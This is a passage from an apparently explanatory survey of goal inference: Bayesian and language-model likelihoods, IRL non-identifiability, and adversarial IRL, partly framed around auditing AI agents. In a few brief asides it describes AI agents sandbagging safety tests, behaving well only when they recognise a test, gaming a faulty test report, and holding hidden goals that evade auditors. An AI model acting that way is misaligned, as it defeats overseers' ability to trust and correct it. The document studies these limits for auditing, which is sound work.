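where π_g(sₜ) is the action the policy for goal g would take in state sₜ, aₜ is the action the actor took and T is the number of actions. The goal with the highest score wins.

Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the policies. Behavioural cloning trains a policy directly to predict the demonstrated actions. GAIL and AIRL train a policy against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The baseline, GRAQL, learns by trial and error how to reach each goal efficiently. The table shows F1 scores on a small grid after the observer has seen the first 30% of the trajectory. In the imperfect trajectories, the actor made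 needless turns before each action.

| Behaviour and number of goals | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect, 2 goals | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Imperfect, 6 goals | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Optimal, 2 goals | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Optimal, 6 goals | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Cloning helped most with imperfect behaviour and many goals, but it did worse than the baseline when the actor was optimal. In a test modelled on the park example, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1.00, while GRAQL scored between about 0.3 and 0.5. The conditions were favourable because the test actor had the same artificial habit as the demonstrator. The test also used only seven training demonstrations and three test trajectories per goal.

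The scores are not probabilities, and Elhadad and colleagues leave calibrated probabilities to future work. With discrete actions such as clicks, the score also gives too little weight to decisive evidence. An action that is almost impossible under a goal can nearly rule out that goal when Bayes' rule is used, but here it adds only a limited penalty, which the other steps dilute.

In software environments, collecting demonstrations for every goal takes the most work. An auditor can do this fairly easily with an AI agent by assigning it each goal and running it repeatedly, but only for goals already on the auditor's list.

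### Describing behaviour as a short program

Some behaviour is routine enough that an observer can predict it without knowing its purpose. An agent that repeats a failed download every ten seconds may be following a retry rule. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method that looks for such rules directly. ROTE uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the recorded actions, then weights the programs using Bayes' rule.

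Each program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others, so an occasional wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. With six possible actions and ε set at 0.1, for example, the observed action has a probability of 0.9 if the program predicted it and 0.02 if it didn't. Each wrong prediction therefore lowers a program's likelihood by a factor of 45 relative to one that predicted correctly.

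Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where actors patrol or move coloured blocks. It predicted people's next actions more accurately than behavioural cloning, direct prompting of a language model or another Bayesian method, and about as accurately as human observers. Human observers were much better at predicting actions in some tasks, including one with a clear goal, moving all the pink blocks to a corner. However, the people whose actions were predicted had been given scripts to act out, which suits a method that looks for scripts. ROTE also beat the other methods at predicting which tools language-model agents would use for household chores in a simulator.

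ROTE predicts actions, so it doesn't by itself identify the actor's goal. A program that opens a page, copies a price and moves on could describe a shopper or someone monitoring a competitor. ROTE is more useful for identifying which parts of a record are routine and therefore give little evidence about the goal.

### Using a language model as the likelihood

A language model can supply the likelihoods without the domain model that planning methods need. The observer gives it the record so far and a candidate instruction, and reads off the probability it assigns to the user's next action. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-likelihood of the whole trajectory:

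log P(τ | g) = Σ log π_LM(aₜ | hₜ, g)

A long typed query has a low probability under every goal, but this doesn't bias the result, because the observer scores the same text for each goal.

In this invented example, the two candidate goals have equal priors.

| Action | Cancel the subscription | Check the renewal date |
|---|---|---|
| Open the account page | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open the subscription page | 0.5 | 0.4 |
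| Click "Cancel subscription" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Click back | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −4.89 | −4.93 |
| Posterior | 51% | 49% |

The third click favours cancelling by five to one, and the fourth favours checking the date by six to one, so the two goals are almost equally likely. If the observer thinks 0.05 is too low because people often hit the back button by accident, and raises it to 0.15, the probability that the goal is cancelling becomes 76%.

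That correction allows for slips under only one of the goals. Someone checking the date might also have clicked "Cancel subscription" by accident. If the observer raises that likelihood from 0.1 to 0.2 as well, the probability that the goal was to cancel falls to 61%. The observer can't tell from the actions which click was the slip without assuming something about how people err.

Researchers have used language models to supply likelihoods in several ways. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a planner to score a team's actions and GPT-3 to score a spoken request such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" They combined the two to get goal probabilities, which had a correlation of 0.96 with human judgements. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language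 model to estimate how likely each action is under each hypothesis, then applies Bayes' rule by ordinary arithmetic. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), the model lists the actions that would be likely under each goal and assesses how well the recorded actions match them.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use the likelihoods to detect when the list of candidate goals is incomplete. Along with these goals, they ask the model to play a person with no stated goal. If this "Unspecified" option explains the user's words better than any candidate does, the system proposes new goals. They tested this check on conversation, but it could also work on clicks.

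*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process by having a language model propose possible goals and beliefs and estimate every probability that connects them to the actor's behaviour. If the answer is too uncertain, the system adds another factor, such as what the actor believed, or looks further back in the record. In one story, a monkey damages a florist's roses without the florist knowing, and the question is whether the florist thinks the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first model of the situation gave a probability of 50%, so the system added the florist's goal and the fact that the florist had started arranging the bouquet.

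AutoToM averaged 80.9% across five benchmarks of questions about what people believe and want, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the model it used for its estimates. On the benchmark with the longest contexts, AutoToM scored 75.5% and GPT-4o scored 44.0%. These benchmarks contain stories and household scenes, not records of software use. Zhang and colleagues also report that AutoToM's likelihoods may be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, which is common in software. AutoToM was the other Bayesian method that ROTE beat at predicting actions, although Jha and colleagues ran AutoToM on small open models.

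### Calibration and projection

An assistant that acts on its inferences needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that goals it rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time. A wrong error model can spoil calibration even when the ranking is good. In the blocks test, Bayesian IRL with advance access ranked the true goal first in 96% of problems at the three-quarter point but gave it an average probability of only 0.45. It assumed too much noise, so it updated too little on each action. SIPS, whose settings matched the data, ranked the true goal first in 91% of problems and gave it an average probability of 0.90.

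Language models can make a similar mistake. Gusmão and colleagues describe a model that was shown one block being placed on another and assigned every goal the same likelihood, because the move could be a step towards many arrangements. But an action that is possible under every goal may still be much more probable under some of them. AutoToM risks the opposite mistake, unjustified confidence, because it keeps adjusting its model until its confidence in an answer is high enough, without checking whether that confidence is justified.

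The likelihoods a language model assigns to actions can also reflect how the model itself would behave. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of choosing the gamble with the higher average payout, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what people did. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that newer reasoning models still maximise expected gains by default, at least when making their own choices.

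Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer people's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others act rationally. This weakens some of the evidence for SIPS, its extension by Alanqary and colleagues, and the method that used GPT-3. All three matched human judgements well, but a method that does so may also share their errors.

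*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct test, using 31,865 real Amazon shopping sessions to measure how well models predict a shopper's next action. The best model without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. Training the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on real sessions with added reasoning raised its accuracy from 4.25% to 17.26%. A model with low accuracy can still be useful as a likelihood, because a page offers many possible clicks and the observer needs only the relative probabilities under each goal. The models in this test also weren't given the shopper's goal, and they are now old. Still, the gain from training suggests that general knowledge of shopping is a poor substitute for data on how people shop. In *OPeRA* (2025), another set of real sessions, 20.8% of clicks involved reviews and only 6.4% were purchases.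 A model that assumes shoppers go straight to a suitable product would assign low probability to much of this behaviour.

An auditor can measure how often an AI agent makes mistakes by running it many times on harmless tasks and counting how often it backtracks, repeats a step or edits the wrong file. Without such a count, the auditor's conclusion can depend on the error rate they assume, as in the earlier example of the coding agent that edited a test.

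## What behaviour alone can and cannot reveal about a goal

A better error model or a longer record can't remove every doubt about a goal. Even if an observer knew exactly what an actor would do in every state of an environment, and knew that the actor never made mistakes, several reward functions would usually explain the behaviour equally well. Most of what researchers know about this non-identifiability comes from work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Some sources of non-identifiability are harmless, but others could cause an assistant or an auditor to seriously misjudge a goal.

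### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Suppose an agent sorts a folder of invoices by date. One reward function that fits this behaviour gives every arrangement of the files a value of zero. Every policy is optimal under this reward function, including sorting the invoices, shuffling them or deleting them.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as

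(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

where R lists the reward of each state, and P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 by which the actor multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to an actor that follows the policy, so the condition says that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to more valuable states. If R is zero, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy.

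The observer needs an extra rule to exclude the zero reward. Ng and Russell's rule favours rewards under which the observed action beats the best alternative by a wide margin. The observer could instead assume that an actor with no preferences chooses at random. With ten possible actions at each step, any particular run of six actions would then have a probability of one in a million, which would weigh heavily against the zero reward under Bayes' rule.

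Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change behaviour. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare the difference to counting in dollars or cents. Their result assumes a task that never ends. If an agent could decide when to finish, adding a positive constant to the reward for each step might give it a reason to delay.

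### Moving a reward to an earlier or later step

A less obvious change adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here the potential h can assign any number to each state. Researchers call this potential shaping, and adversarial IRL includes a term of the same form in the model it trains.

In this invented example, an agent gets administrator access to a computer, installs an update and logs out. The original reward is 10 for installing the update. The potential is 10 while the agent has access but hasn't yet installed the update, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

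| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get administrator access | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Install the update | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Log out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The new reward leads to the same actions as the original, even though it seems to describe an agent that wants administrator access and doesn't care about the update. An agent that gained access and then waited would lose 1 per step, and one that logged out without installing the update would lose 10. Installing the update immediately beats each alternative by the same amount as under the original reward.

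This works for any potential because the added terms mostly cancel. Over n steps, their discounted sum is γⁿh(sₙ) − h(s₀), which depends only on where the actor starts and ends. If the potential is zero at the end, every plan from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also shows that, apart from rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

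An agent that wanted to keep its access would not log out, so logging out suggests that the agent does not have that goal. But an auditor who reads an inferred reward one step at a time could mistake a step that is merely useful to the agent for something it values in itself.

Rewards for chance outcomes have a similar ambiguity. Suppose "Retry" completes a failed download half the time, and nothing later depends on the result. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure averages 5, and so does the reverse. An agent with either reward would press "Retry" if the alternative were worth 3. If the success rate rose to 90%, the averages would become 9 and 1, and only the agent rewarded for success would still press it. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two rewards rank all policies identically only if they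 differ by rescaling, potential shaping or shifting reward between chance outcomes without changing the average.

### Steps that serve several goals

Some rewards produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Suppose an agent answering a customer's question opens an account page that shows both past orders and payment details. Its goal may require only the orders, or the payment details as well. As long as the page shows both, opening it is the best next step under either goal.

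Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an actor always takes the shortest route to square x. The actor may want only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through y when this doesn't make the route longer. Its behaviour in a maze with different walls reveals that y is valuable too. Its behaviour in another maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

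A language-model agent may take a step that serves no goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B on grids containing a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the target, the agent always collected the key. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its unnecessary moves were towards the key. Similarly, collecting a password might be weak evidence that an agent plans to use it.

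### Preferences and mistakes

The examples so far assume an actor that makes no mistakes. Without that assumption, the ambiguity becomes much worse. Suppose a user closes a reminder to install an update every day for a month. At least four explanations fit:

| What the user wants | How the user chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid the update | Acts on their preferences |
| To have the update | Puts off tedious tasks |
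| Nothing in particular | Closes every pop-up out of habit |
| To have the update | Always does the opposite of what they want |

An assistant that could install the update overnight needs to know which explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner. They show that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Observing the user in more situations doesn't necessarily help, since a planner that does the opposite of what the user wants can fit the new behaviour too.

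Preferring the simplest explanation seems like a natural solution, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. Three unhelpful explanations come close to that minimum:

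- The actor has zero reward and a planner that always produces the observed policy.
- The actor gets a reward for each action it happens to take, and always chooses the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The actor gets a penalty for each action it happens to take, and always chooses the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic explanation of people's behaviour would have to describe their biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner makes the explanation only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it.

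These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture. Even if that conjecture is false, an observer has to assume something about how the actor chooses, and can't derive that assumption from the actor's behaviour alone.

An auditor who measures an AI agent's error rate on harmless tasks also assumes that the agent is trying to succeed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* points out that repeated failure may reflect a lack of ability, and that an agent with other goals might fail a safety test deliberately.

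### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate show that a nearly correct model of how people choose does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of about 0.5 means that the rewards are roughly unrelated.

An error in the discount factor alone can mislead the observer. In the update example, suppose the agent loses 90 by getting administrator access and gains 110 by installing the update, and its discount factor is 0.8. The total is −90 + 0.8 × 110 = −2, so the agent logs out immediately. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would calculate −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9 for the same reward. The observer would therefore reject the true reward, and might conclude that the agent has no use for the update.

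A smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect if the reward contains larger numbers. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true if the observer is wrong about how likely an action is to lead to each outcome.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent clicks "Save" 505 times and "Save a copy" 495 times. A slight preference for either button could easily produce those counts, but the two possible rewards rank the buttons in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. The distance measure deliberately ignores the strength of a preference, and an agent this close to indifferent loses little if an assistant gets its preference wrong. Excluding weak rewards doesn't remove the problem, because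 large values in a reward can mostly cancel through potential shaping.

Assuming the wrong amount of randomness does less damage when the observer knows the full policy and the actor follows a Boltzmann policy, because the inferred ranking of policies doesn't change. With short records, the same mistake can still make the inferences poorly calibrated, as it did in the tests of Bayesian IRL.

These are worst-case results, so a single pair of strange rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if the method works well for most others. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding implausible rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't among those excluded. In the example above, an observer who knew that the agent loses almost nothing by getting access could rule out the penalty of 90.

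### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh also show that if an observer can design the environments and the actor always behaves optimally, a few well-chosen tests can reveal the reward of each state as precisely as the observer likes, up to rescaling.

Suppose an agent's work can leave a document in any of eight states, such as sent, archived or deleted. The observer divides the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. The agent's choices show which state in each pair is at least as valuable as the other. All the pairs can share one environment, so the observer can narrow the eight candidates to the most valuable state in three rounds and find the least valuable in three more.

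The observer then offers the agent a choice between staying in one of the other states and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the certain state has a value of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round halves the range of possible values, so seven rounds locate the value to within 0.01. The observer can test all the remaining states at once, which brings the total to 13 environments. In general, the number of environments grows only in proportion to log(d ÷ ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error.

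Even this procedure can't exclude the zero reward, so Amin and Singh require a correct answer only for actors that have preferences. The procedure also assumes that the actor's reward is the same in every environment and depends only on the current state, which rules out potential shaping. Amin and Singh acknowledge that observers can't usually change an environment so freely. An auditor can reset a virtual machine and change its files, but can't make every command lead to whatever state they choose.

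They therefore also consider an observer who must choose from a fixed set of environments, which they tested using ten-by-ten mazes. In each maze, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze, even the best method misjudged the value of some square by more than 5 on average. They report that an observer can effectively identify the true reward by repeatedly choosing the maze expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards.

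Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, relax some of the assumptions and study actors that balance reward against keeping their choices random. They show that an observer can work out which reward such an actor is pursuing by seeing it pursue that reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the update example, two rewards that lead to the same behaviour at a discount factor of 0.9 would lead to different behaviour at 0.8.

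For an AI agent, the assumption that the reward stays constant may be the hardest to check. If an agent recognised a test and behaved well only during it, the observer's estimate of its goal would be precise but wrong.

### When the goal is known but the agent's beliefs are not

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Suppose a coding agent wants to satisfy its user. In training, a passing test report always accompanied a working program, so the agent didn't need to learn which of the two satisfied users. In the new environment, a fault makes every report show a pass. The agent can stop working if it believes users care about the report, but should continue if it believes they care about the program. The training record doesn't show which belief the agent holds.

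Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can still predict about an agent from its behaviour. They assume the agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what. They also assume the agent is grounded in its training environment, meaning that its model gives the correct probability of every outcome for every decision it could take there. This is plausible for an agent trained thoroughly in that environment with reinforcement learning. A grounded agent may still not know why the outcomes occur, or what would happen if someone changed the environment.

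Their Theorem 1 concerns an intervention that forces some variables to take the values z, as the fault does with the test report. Let c be what the agent observes before it decides, and let Y be its utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest expected utility that decision d could have in any world model consistent with the data is

L(d) = P_d(c, z) × E_d[Y | c, z] ÷ (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))

and the highest is

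U(d) = (P_d(c, z) × E_d[Y | c, z] + 1 − P_d(z)) ÷ (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z))

where P_d and E_d are the probabilities and averages seen in training when the agent takes decision d. The observer can rule out a decision d′ if and only if L(d) > U(d′) for some other decision d. In words, the worst case for one decision must be better than the best case for the other.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is for patients to recover, and its training data include a blood-pressure indicator that can be 0 or 1. The new patients also take a drug that sets the indicator to 1. The table shows two world models that fit the training data equally well. Each of the five groups contains a fifth of the patients, but the observer can't see which group a patient belongs to.

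| Patient group | Indicator in training | Successful treatment in training | With the drug: first model | With the drug: second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | B | A |
| Recovery with A, with B | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

An agent with the first model would choose B for the new patients, and one with the second would choose A. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose indicator was already 1, so the observer knows how they respond. The other 60% might all recover or all fail to recover under either treatment.

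The two formulas simplify because the agent observes nothing about a patient before deciding. Patients who recovered with an indicator of 1 made up 0.2 of the total under A and 0.4 under B. The recovery rate with the drug is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8 for A, and between 0.4 and 1.0 for B. B's advantage over A could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's advantage over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

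The ranges would be narrower if the forced value had been common in the training data. If 95% of patients already had an indicator of 1, each range would be only 0.05 wide. Observing the agent in several environments in which it is grounded can also narrow the ranges.

Weaker assumptions widen these bounds. If the agent's probabilities may differ slightly from the true ones (a total variation distance of up to 0.1), the lower bounds fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient. The lower bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the agent knows that something about the environment has changed but the observer can't tell how the agent interprets the change, the observer can't rule out any decision.

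### How much the ambiguity matters in practice

One reply to these results is that observers usually need only to predict what an actor will do in likely situations. Amin and Singh accept this as a reasonable aim, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a program learning to imitate an expert doesn't need to know the expert's true intentions. Potential shaping doesn't matter for this purpose, such as when an assistant fills in forms the way its user does, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged in any environment with the same discount factor.

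The reply is weaker when the assistant does something the user has never done. Someone who closes update reminders will probably close tomorrow's, whatever the reason, but this doesn't show whether they would welcome an overnight installation. The reply is weaker still for an auditor, who often wants to know what an agent would do with more access or less supervision. Those situations may be rare in the record, and they are the ones in which an assigned goal and a hidden one are most likely to lead to different actions.

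Another reply is that observers can use what they already know about plausible goals. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people understand one another this way, and hope that a few assumptions about preferences and planning would let an observer infer the rest from data. Such assumptions are usually safe for people using ordinary software, where someone who books a flight, for example, almost always does so for travel.

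Shared assumptions can also make observers agree on the wrong answer, as the two readers of Berkovitch and colleagues' phone recordings sometimes did.

Observers have less experience with AI agents than with human users, and their strongest evidence for a prior about an agent's goal is the instruction it was given. But the auditor wants to check whether the agent is following that instruction. If a hidden goal would produce the same record as the assigned one, the auditor is left with the prior they started with. To tell the two goals apart, they have to put the agent in a situation where the goals lead to different actions.

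## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

An observer often can't put an actor in a new situation, but can try to learn a reward function that predicts what it would do there. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) tries to do this by separating what the actor wants from the layout of the environment where it acted. It combines maximum-entropy IRL, which fits rewards to behaviour, with a technique that imitates an expert by trying to fool a classifier. The "expert" is whoever produced the recorded trajectories.

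### Maximum-entropy IRL

For a given reward function, several policies may be equally good, so the observer can't tell which behaviour to expect. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, removes this ambiguity by assuming that the expert acts as randomly as possible while still favouring higher rewards. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of a trajectory in an environment without chance events as

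P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) ÷ Z

where R(τ) is the discounted total reward of the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every possible trajectory. If a site offered only three ways to make a booking, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the expert would choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

The observer adjusts the reward function to make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. Each adjustment raises the reward for what the expert did and lowers it for what an actor with the current reward function would do. The adjustments stop when the two kinds of behaviour match on average.

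Maximum-entropy IRL is hard to compute because its normalising constant, Z, is a sum over every possible trajectory. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, the sum has 10²⁰ terms. Older algorithms avoid listing them all by recomputing the best policy after each adjustment to the reward function, which is very slow in a large environment. Maximum-entropy IRL also doesn't determine which of the many reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour is the true one.

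### Imitation without a reward function

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that if an observer fits an unrestricted reward function by maximum-entropy IRL and then trains a policy on it, the policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as the expert does. A program that only needs to imitate the expert can therefore train a policy to match those frequencies directly, without learning a reward function first.

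Their method, GAIL, alternates between training a policy and a classifier. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy learns to take steps that the classifier misclassifies as the expert's. On a simulated humanoid robot, GAIL matched the expert's performance with every amount of data Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of it.

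GAIL doesn't produce a statement of the expert's goal. Once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, the classifier can't distinguish the policy's steps from the expert's, so it gives every step a probability of 0.5, whether the step achieved the goal or was a detour. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* therefore doesn't count GAIL as a full IRL method. An observer can still use GAIL to compare candidate goals, as GRAIL does.

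### How AIRL recovers a reward

AIRL keeps the contest between policy and classifier but gives the classifier a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) ÷ (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here D is the estimated probability that the expert took the step from state s to state s′ by action a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy in training takes action a in state s. The program calculates π directly from the policy, so the classifier learns only g and h. The function g is meant to become the reward, and h is a potential that absorbs any shaping terms, which would not change behaviour in the original environment.

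Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Train the classifier to tell these steps from the expert's.
3. Give each of the policy's steps a reward of log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s).
4. Improve the policy on this reward by reinforcement learning.

Suppose the expert clicks "Account" on a home page 80% of the time and the policy does so only 20% of the time. If f has reached its correct value, log 0.8, then D is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8 and the reward for the click is log 4, or about 1.39. The policy therefore learns to click "Account" more often. When it also reaches 80%, D falls to 0.5 and the reward falls to zero.

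At that point GAIL's classifier would contain no information about the expert, but f still equals log 0.8. In general, f converges to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Under the maximum-entropy assumption, this is also the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's expected result from that state. If r is the true reward and V(s) is the value of being in state s, the advantage is

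f(s, a, s′) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This has the same form as the classifier's f, with g in place of r and h in place of V. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward and h equals V, each up to a constant, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the current state, and so does g.
- Each action has a predictable outcome.
- The expert follows the maximum-entropy model, and training reaches its optimum.
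- The states are sufficiently connected.

For the last condition, two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Every state must be linked to every other, directly or through a chain of links. A checkout with only "Next" and "Back" buttons doesn't meet this condition. Its customers alternate between odd-numbered and even-numbered pages whatever they choose, so an extra reward for every odd-numbered page would never affect their behaviour. Adding a reload button, which lets them stay on a page, would satisfy the condition.

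Restricting g to states also has a drawback. If an actor cares about how it reaches a result, a reward that depends only on states will miss that preference unless the state records how the result was reached. On one simulated running task, Fu and colleagues' method scored 1,839.8 when the reward could depend on the action and 891.9 when it could not, probably because the true reward for that task also depends on the actor's movements.

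### When a website changes its layout

Suppose a user wants an invoice. The home page has links to "Account" and "Support", and each of those pages has a link called "Documents". In the old layout, the "Documents" link under "Account" opens the invoice and the one under "Support" opens a manual. A redesign swaps the destinations of the two "Documents" links.

The true reward is 10 for reaching the invoice, the discount factor is 0.9, and the session ends when a document opens. For simplicity, the user always makes the best choice. An observer who learns a reward for each combination of page and click could learn the advantage function for the old layout, which is −8.1 for clicking "Support" on the home page and zero for every other combination.

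| First click | Opens in old layout | Opens in new layout | Total from page-and-click reward | Total from true reward in new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Account" | Invoice | Manual | 0 | 0 |
| "Support" | Manual | Invoice | −8.1 | 8.1 |

The page-and-click reward leads to the right document in the old layout. In the new layout, an assistant trained on this reward would still click "Account" and would open the manual, because the learned reward describes the old route to the invoice. Training on the true reward would lead the assistant to find the new route.

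Restricting the reward to pages isn't enough on this small site. A reward of 9 for the account page and nothing for the invoice would fit the old behaviour equally well, and would also fail after the redesign. If the account page had a reload button, however, a user who valued the page itself would stay there and press it, so seeing the user move on to the invoice would rule that reward out.

Fu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In randomly generated environments with 16 states, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the new policy was optimal. When the reward could also depend on actions, the new policy did only slightly better than random choice. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, no method except state-only AIRL reached the target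 consistently. The others learned to repeat the old path, which was now blocked.

A harder test used a simulated four-legged robot with two legs disabled. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, while one copied from GAIL scored −58.8 and failed to move forward. AIRL's reward was therefore useful but imperfect, since training on the true reward gave 315.5.

In the maze, each position also still meant the same thing after the wall moved. A redesigned website may show the invoice on a page that looks different, and g would then have to treat the old and new pages as the same state.

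### What the method needs in software

AIRL needs many demonstrations of the same goal. Fu and colleagues used 50 per task in their imitation tests. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a general problem with IRL methods, which learn each reward from scratch and usually assume that all the demonstrations show one isolated task. A person may book a particular trip only once, and a classifier trained on that one recording could identify it by an incidental detail, such as the name of a hotel they opened. Pooling recordings from many customers would provide more data, but the resulting reward would probably describe what customers generally want, such as a confirmed booking, rather than this person's dates or budget. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes learning from a mixture of tasks and then inferring rewards for similar new ones, which might require fewer demonstrations.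 The problem is much smaller for an AI agent, because an auditor can run it repeatedly.

The method also needs fresh runs in the environment at every round of training. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as many runs as it took to train the expert by reinforcement learning, and AIRL trains its policy in much the same way. For many operating-system tasks, a virtual machine that resets to a saved state can provide these runs, though slowly. On a live shopping site, a half-trained policy might place orders or send messages. Offline versions of IRL use only existing records, but as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in their survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, these methods can't explore actions missing from those records. An offline observer of the invoice example might never learn what was behind the "Support" link.

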